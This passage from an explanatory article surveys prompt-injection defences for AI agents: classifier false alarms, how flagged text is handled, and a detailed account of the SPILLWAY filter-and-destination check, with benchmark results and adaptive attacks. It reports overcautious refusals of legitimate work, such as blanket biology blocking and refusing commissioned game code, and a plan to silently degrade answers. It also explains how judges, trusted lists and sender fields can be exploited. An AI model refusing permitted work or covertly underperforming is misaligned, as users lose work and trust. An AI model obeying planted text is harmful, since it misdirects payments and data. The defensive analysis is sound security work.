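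Famulare's experience is compatible with the 5% figure, which averages over all users. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, so a biologist could expect constant interruptions while a novelist had almost none. The figure also includes correct detections, and it counts sessions instead of requests. If a session had 20 requests, each with the same independent chance of being flagged, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of requests. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports a much higher rate on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, of which Fable 5 refused 9%.

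Anthropic describes the biology false positives as a safety margin. The classifier blocked content that was very likely harmless but resembled content that could help someone build a weapon, because Anthropic judged missing dangerous content far worse than blocking a harmless question. To narrow the margin, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should catch, described harmless uses in more detail, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In its tests, this cut biology-related switches to another model by about 85%. Many of the remaining switches are intentional, since requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a less capable model.

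Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* says that a new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. However, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) says that by September some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Anthropic reported fewer false positives for Fable 5.1 than for Fable 5 at launch, though Fable 5.1's safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5.

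Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games* that developers complained in November about Claude Code refusing to help recreate existing games, even when a client had commissioned the work. Whether such work is legitimate can depend on a contract the model never sees, so even a very good reader of the text could get it wrong.

### How false alarms add up

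The formula for missed attacks also applies to false alarms, with the false positive rate in place of the miss rate. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless tool results and an agent reads 50 independent ones, the probability of no false alarm is 0.99^50, or about 0.61, so false alarms would interrupt about 39% of runs.

| False positive rate per result | 10 results | 50 results | 200 results |
|---|---|---|---|
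| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 1% | 10% | **39%** | 87% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | More than 99.9% |

To interrupt no more than one run in twenty, a filter for an agent that reads 50 results needs a rate of about 0.1%.

Some published detectors seem to flag harmless text often. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, PIGuard cut the number of tasks an agent completed almost by half. That drop doesn't translate directly into a false positive rate, but if each task involved five tool results and any false alarm ruined the task, a rate of about 12% per result would produce a drop of this size.

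In practice, false alarms are not independent. An agent working on a security scanner may find the same suspicious phrase in file after file, while one working on a gardening website may never see it. At the same average rate, this clustering interrupts fewer runs than the formula predicts, but some users can hardly work at all, as Famulare found. A developer should therefore test a filter on the agent's normal work and count interrupted runs separately for each kind of task.

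False alarms also make real attacks harder to notice. Suppose one tool result in 10,000 contains an attack, and the filter catches 95% of attacks but also flags 1% of harmless results. Out of 10,000 results, it will flag about 100 harmless ones and usually the one attack. A person reviewing these alarms will soon stop reading them carefully.

A second, slower check on flagged texts can reduce false alarms. If it clears 90% of them, the false alarm rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the share of interrupted 50-result runs falls from 39% to 5%. But it will also clear some attacks. If it wrongly clears one in ten of the attacks the first filter caught, the share of attacks caught falls from 95% to 85.5%. Because the second check reads only flagged texts, a developer can use a much larger model for it.

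### Blocking, removing or replacing

The harm from a false positive depends on what the harness does next. Suppose the page in the summarise-and-email job is a security article that quotes an attack, and the filter flags the quotation.

| Action | Effect on the user's task | Effect on a later investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Block the page | No summary, but the agent can explain why | Easy to date and locate if the error names the source and the rule |
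| Remove the quotation silently | A summary that may be wrong, with no sign of a gap | Very hard unless the harness keeps its own record |
| Replace it with a visible notice | A summary with a known gap | The notice marks the place, and a log can hold the original |
| Send the job to another model | Possibly a poorer summary | Depends on whether anyone records the switch |

Silent removal is usually the worst choice for a tool result. The colleague who receives the email has no reason to doubt it, and the user doesn't know to check the original page. If the filter leaves a notice such as "the filter removed a suspected instruction here", the agent can mention the gap and the user can look at the page.

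To find the cause of the error in the HERMES.md case, sasha-id had to test groups of commit messages, keep the group that still caused the error, and divide it again until one string remained. An error message that quoted the matching string would have made this search unnecessary.

Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes Anthropic's initial plan to make Fable 5's answers subtly worse, without telling the user, when a request seemed aimed at building a competing model. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After an outcry, it made these safeguards visible and apologised. The disadvantage of visible safeguards, according to Anthropic, is that they are easier to work around, so keeping them robust would mean more false positives for a while.

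This argument is weaker for tool results. A stranger who plants text on a web page usually can't see the agent's context, so they learn nothing from a notice placed in it. But an agent that replies to the sender, for example by email, could reveal the notice, so the harness should show it to the user and keep it out of the reply.

Sending a flagged job to another model interrupts the user less than blocking the job. Fable 5 still scored 53% on Humanity's Last Exam, a record at the time, with Opus 4.8 answering the questions it refused. But the second model may be easier to attack, as Opus 4.8 was in Anthropic's September tests. A false alarm could move a harmless job, along with any untrusted pages in its context, to a model that is more likely to follow instructions in those pages.

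For an agent that only reads and summarises, it is usually best to replace a fixed trigger string with a visible placeholder. Conversation markers need more care because a placeholder made one attack more successful on some models. Blocking is safer when missing text could change an action, such as when an agent pays a bill after the filter has removed a line from it. If the agent's job is to inspect documents, the harness should record a blocked document as unexamined.

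With any of these methods, the harness should record the source of the text, the rule that matched and the position of the match. If the harness also keeps the original text, it should store that text where agents don't normally read, so that the string doesn't set off the filter again.

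## Removing instructions by rule and checking the agent's actions

*SPILLWAY*, which Woosang Lim, Yeseul Chang and Jaewoo Lee published in November 2026, combines an input filter with a separate check on the agent's actions. The filter removes suspicious passages from tool results using fixed rules, without a language model. The check then blocks any payment, message or file whose destination came only from text that a stranger could have written. The system also keeps the removed text and uses it to settle doubtful cases.

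### What the filter removes

The filter cleans each tool result before the model reads it. Its rules cover four kinds of text, all of which could also turn up in harmless documents:

| What the filter removes | Harmless text that might match |
|---|---|
| Forged conversation turns, including the text inside them | A tutorial on chat templates |
| The wrapper that AgentDojo's standard attack puts around its instructions | A paper that reprints the attack |
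| Text that addresses the agent about its task or answer, or dictates a tool call | A help page with advice for AI agents |
| A claim that a payee's account has changed, along with the new account | A notice from a supplier that really has changed banks |

SPILLWAY removes the attacker's sentence along with the markers of the forged turn, so the model has less to follow. A filter that deletes only the markers leaves that sentence in the input.

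The rule about payees is unusual because it targets a false statement instead of an order. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the model-based filter handled attacks that use false statements worst.

The filter replaces the text it removes with a placeholder and normally keeps everything around it. But when it finds text addressed to the agent, it removes everything from there to the end of the tool result. A help page that opened with a remark to AI agents would lose nearly all its content. The rules about payees and about text addressed to the agent matched nothing in AgentDojo's harmless data, but a benchmark's invented inbox is much less varied than a real one.

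### How the check treats a payment

Many tools return data in labelled fields, and the tool's maker declares what each field holds. For example, a bank's tool might list past payments, each with a recipient, an amount and a description. The recipient is a typed field, reserved for an account, while the description is free text that can hold anything, including an instruction.

SPILLWAY copies the destinations in typed fields to a list before the harness turns the data into text for the model. When the agent proposes an action, the check first tests whether the destination is new, meaning that it appears in the tool results but not in the user's request. Let T be the text of the request, U the text of the tool results, I the list of destinations from typed fields and V the free text. The basic rule for a destination x is then

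if x ∈ U and x ∉ T, allow the action only if x ∈ I and x ∉ V

Suppose a user asks the agent to pay the rent to the same account as last month. The agent opens the list of past payments and finds the landlord's account number in the recipient field. The number counts as new because it isn't in the user's request, but the payment goes through because the number comes from a typed field and no free text repeats it.

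Suppose an email in the user's inbox claims that the landlord has changed banks, and the agent therefore tries to pay the new account. The check blocks the payment because the new account number appears only in the body of the email and isn't on the list. A more convincing email wouldn't change this, because the check only compares account numbers.

| Where the account number appears | What happens to the payment |
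|---|---|
| In the user's request | Allowed |
| Only in a typed field | Allowed |
| In a typed field and in free text | Refused at first, but a judge model may allow it |
| Only in free text | Refused at first, but a judge model may allow it |
| In text that the filter removed | **Refused**, and nobody asks the judge |

The check in the third row can delay a correct payment. If the agent had also read an invoice showing the landlord's real account number, the check would block the payment at first, even though the number matched last month's.

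An attacker might try to get a destination onto the list, so only tools that read data can add to it, not tools that send messages or make payments. But a lookup adds nothing if the agent used a value from untrusted text to make it.

The rules are stricter for some other actions. The agent can't give a person access to a workspace if that person's name appears only in tool results, and no judge can override this rule. It can't delete anything unless the user asked for a deletion. Bookings need different rules because the agent chooses a hotel rather than sending data to it. If the user asked for the cheapest hotel, the system compares the prices in the typed listing and refuses to book any but the cheapest.

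### Why the system keeps what it removes

Users often want the agent to take a destination from free text. For example, a user might ask it to send a report to the address in the meeting notes, and a strict check would block that.

SPILLWAY handles some of these cases with fixed rules. For example, if the user names a person, the system can accept a contact detail that belongs to that person. Most other refused actions go to the judge, a copy of Google's open model Gemma 4 that runs on the developer's machine. The judge must answer whether the user's task implies this recipient and whether the user asked for this action with this content. The action goes ahead only if both answers are yes, and a missing answer counts as no.

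An attacker can fool the judge too. When the researchers ran the judge without the filter, it approved a transfer to the attacker's account in a task to "pay the bill" and accepted the attacker's address as a participant in a meeting. In the first case, the user expects the account number to come from the bill, so a false number fits the request as well as the real one.

The system therefore searches the removed text for the refused destination before it calls the judge. If the account number is there, the payment stays refused. This check matters most when the number also appears in a passage that the filter missed, because the agent can then still propose the payment.

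The researchers express the judge's power as a limit that holds for any judge, however bad. Let L be the actions that the system allows without the judge. Let R be the refused actions that may go to the judge, which leaves out any whose destination is in the removed text. Then

L ⊆ allowed actions ⊆ L ∪ R

A judge that approved every action would let through everything in R and nothing else, but the size of R depends on the filter. If an attacker words a false claim so that no rule matches it, the account number isn't in the removed text, and only the judge can block the payment.

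### Results on AgentDojo

The researchers ran AgentDojo's standard attack on GPT-4o mini and two of Alibaba's open models, Qwen3-Coder 30B and Qwen3-8B. Each model worked through four sets of tasks (banking, Slack, travel and office work). The twelve combinations of model and task set gave 2,847 attacked cases. An attack counted as successful only if the agent sent something to a destination the user had never named.

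| Defence | How it works | Tasks completed, no attack (%) | Tasks completed under attack (%) | Attack success rate (%) | Combinations with a successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 54.0 | 41.7 | 30.5 | 12 |
| SPILLWAY | Filters by rule and checks destinations | 52.2 | **47.4** | **0.0** | **0** |
| MELON | Reruns the agent with the user's task hidden, to detect a hijack | 52.6 | 31.4 | 9.4 | 10 |
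| Progent | Has a model write a policy on tool use | 43.7 | 37.1 | 3.1 | 11 |
| DRIFT | Compares each tool call with a plan | 46.0 | 45.3 | 1.6 | 7 |
| ROPE | Has a model decide which sources a task may use, then checks where values came from | 39.5 | 34.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text for the model | 52.8 | 40.3 | 28.3 | 12 |
| Protect AI's detector | Classifies tool results | 33.2 | 23.0 | 6.0 | 10 |

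The attack succeeded in none of the 2,847 cases, so the researchers calculate with 95% confidence that its true success rate is below 0.1%. This bound applies only to this one attack template, and only if the cases are independent.

Agents with SPILLWAY completed more tasks under attack than agents with no defence, because the attack no longer distracted them. GPT-4o mini's completion rate on office work rose from 39.8% to 86.3%. With no attack, however, SPILLWAY lowered the three models' average completion rate on the Slack tasks from 68.3% to 57.1%, a drop that the overall averages don't show. The strict rule about giving people access may be one reason.

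The table is somewhat unfair to Progent and ROPE because both rely on a model to set the rules for each task, and here that was the same small model that ran the agent. In another test, the researchers ran GPT-4o mini on seven sets of tasks. Three came from AgentDyn, a newer benchmark in which many tasks involve sending things to recipients named in tool results. Under attack, ROPE completed 36.1% of tasks when GPT-4o mini set its rules and 46.8% when Claude Opus 4.8 did. SPILLWAY completed 55.3%, again with no successful attack, while some attacks succeeded against ROPE with Opus in three of the seven sets.

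All three models are also weak by current standards. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the same standard attack worked only 0.3% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so a low rate on a model like that would be little evidence that a defence works. The zero attack success rate is more informative on weak models, but it doesn't show how many tasks a stronger agent would complete under SPILLWAY's rules.

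The system adds little overhead. On Qwen3-8B, it called its judge 0.43 times per Slack task and 0.05 times per office task, and each task took at most half a second longer than with no defence. DRIFT added almost ten model calls and about ten seconds per task.

### What each part contributes

In an ablation, researchers switch off parts of a system to see what each one does. The *SPILLWAY* ablation used Qwen3-8B:

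| Version | Slack tasks completed under attack (%) | Travel tasks completed under attack (%) | Attacks that reached the attacker's destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check alone | 18.1 | 24.3 | None |
| Check and filter | 28.6 | 34.3 | None |
| Check, filter and judge | 28.6 | 33.6 | None |

The check alone stopped every attack on all four sets of tasks. Adding the filter helped the agent finish the user's work. Without the filter, an agent that reads a planted instruction may keep proposing the attacker's action and being refused instead of carrying on with the task. The filter raised task completion by about ten percentage points on both Slack and travel.

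None of the versions used the filter without the check, so the ablation doesn't show how many attacks the filter would stop by itself.

The judge made little difference for this model. Averaged over all four sets, the agent completed 35.4% of tasks under attack without the judge and 35.9% with it. Banking improved from 37.5% to 43.1%, but office work fell from 41.2% to 38.2%. Repeated runs of the full system varied by up to about four points on a single set, so the overall difference could easily be chance. The judge also approved the attacker's account when it ran without the filter. A developer could reasonably leave the judge out of an agent that pays only accounts its owner has typed or paid before.

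### How closely the rules fit the tests

One of the filter's rules matches the wrapper that AgentDojo's standard attack uses, so the main test used an attack the filter's designers already knew. A real attacker has no reason to use that wrapper, and the task completion figures are probably too high for attacks that the rules don't recognise. This doesn't cast doubt on the attack success rate of zero, since the check alone achieved the same rate on Qwen3-8B.

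A test with a different attack supports this. PISmith is an attacking model trained by reinforcement learning, in which it was rewarded for successful attacks. The researchers replayed its texts on GPT-4o mini. Attacks succeeded 56.8% of the time with no defence and 0.7% with SPILLWAY, so the check still worked. But the agent with SPILLWAY completed only 26.5% of its tasks, compared with 61.2% under the standard attack. PISmith was more disruptive, which explains part of the fall, since agents with no defence also did much worse. The filter probably also recognised fewer of the texts. With DRIFT, the agent completed more tasks (42.8%), but 6.4% of attacks succeeded.

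The researchers also replayed 389 attacks released by Ma and colleagues, all written by a program that revised its texts against Progent. An earlier version of SPILLWAY let through about 1% of them, or about four. The researchers then used four of the 389 as examples when they wrote the rules about payees and about text addressed to the agent, and the new version stopped all 389. Updating the rules this way is sensible, but the new version should do well on these attacks because some of them were used to write its rules.

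They therefore tried two more sets of 144 banking attacks that they had not used to write the rules. No attack in the first set succeeded. In the second, two attacks (1.4%) sent a payment to an account the attacker had specified, and AgentDojo's scoring counted only one of them. The new rules appear to work on more than the four examples, but they don't stop every attack.

SPILLWAY also stopped every attack in a replay of ChatInject's forged conversation turns. But in all of these replays, the people or programs that wrote the attacks had never tried them on SPILLWAY. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive tests broke defences whose original test results had looked just as good.

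The check may hold up better than those defences because rewording helps an attacker only if the defence reacts to wording, and the basic check compares destinations. The filter, the judge and the rules that accept a named person's contact details are more exposed, and the researchers say the judge and those rules still need adaptive tests.

Ma and colleagues provide independent evidence for this distinction. Their program had six rounds to improve each attack, and its only feedback was whether an attempt had succeeded. On GPT-4o mini, the success rate against the classifier PIGuard rose from zero with the standard attack to 28.0%. The rate was 17.3% when the user had specified the whole task, but 54.2% when the user had told the agent to do whatever a document said, such as everything on a to-do list. In that second kind of task, the attack can look like ordinary data, so a filter has no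 suspicious instruction to find.

Progent, DRIFT and ROPE restrict what the agent may do, and none let through more than 11% of attacks in any group of tasks. Ma and colleagues did not test SPILLWAY, but its destination check also restricts the agent's actions and resembles ROPE's.

### The right destination with the wrong content

The guarantee covers only where an action goes. If a web page causes the agent to put a false claim in a summary, and the summary goes to the colleague the user named, the check allows it. The check also allows the disputed refund described earlier, where only the amount is false. *SPILLWAY* states explicitly that a check on destinations does not cover content of this kind. The filter may catch some of it, but this is not guaranteed.

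The guarantee also assumes that attackers can write only free text. This is a strong assumption for email, because anyone who sends a message supplies the address in its typed sender field. The system accepts that address because the user may well want the agent to reply to it.

The researchers tested this case by sending the planted emails from the attacker's own address. None of the attacks succeeded in 126 cases, but only one succeeded against an agent with no defence, so the test was too easy to show much. In that one case, the attacker's address had entered the list through the sender field, and the check refused the action only because the body of the email repeated the address.

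A genuine entry on a trusted list can become unsafe. O'Reilly's *Beyond Prompt Injection* describes a case in which researchers paid about five dollars to register an expired domain that was still on Salesforce's list of trusted destinations, then got data sent to it. The traffic looked normal to every security control because it went to an approved address. A check like SPILLWAY's would have the same weakness if a tool's typed field still held the old domain, because the check tests where the address came from, not who owns it now.

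A developer also has to describe the tools correctly. SPILLWAY recognises a tool's purpose from the verb at the start of its name, using 11 verbs for reading, 22 for writing, 10 for deleting and 11 for granting access. It recognises destinations from 19 argument names, and AgentDyn needed six more. A new set of tools needs its own entries. If a tool with a harmless name also sends data, the check may not examine it. A tool that returns a web page or a log as one block of text has no typed fields, so any destination in that text has to go through the judge or one of the other rules.

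### Taking the decision away from untrusted text

Another way to limit an agent's actions is to take away tools it doesn't need. *AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) sorts tools into low-risk ones, which mostly read data, and high-risk ones, which change something. While the agent is reading, it has only the low-risk tools. If it proposes a high-risk action, a judge model compares the action with a summary of the task so far. In the paper's example, a file tells the agent to send money, but the payment tool isn't available. This works well when the task involves no payment. If the user has asked the agent to pay a bill, the payment tool has to be available, and the agent could still be misled about which account to pay.

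CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, separates control from untrusted data. One model sees the user's request but no tool results, and writes a short program that fixes the steps in advance. A second model reads the untrusted text and extracts values such as an email address, but has no tools. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), separate software runs the program and tags each value with its source and with who may read it. A policy then uses the tags to allow or deny each tool call. The tags are necessary because a planted instruction can't add a step but can still make the second model return the wrong address. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed the design because it doesn't depend on a model recognising attacks, but he worried that users would have to write policies and approve so many actions that they'd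 stop reading the requests. Ma and colleagues found it the most effective of the ten defences they tested, though it reduced task completion the most on four of five models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) showed that CaMeL's protection can also fail when one agent gives work to another, because text that the first agent treats as untrusted can reach the second as part of its instructions. The paper's remedy, sending instructions and untrusted values through separate channels, reduced the attack success rate from 0.2% with ordinary CaMeL agents to zero.
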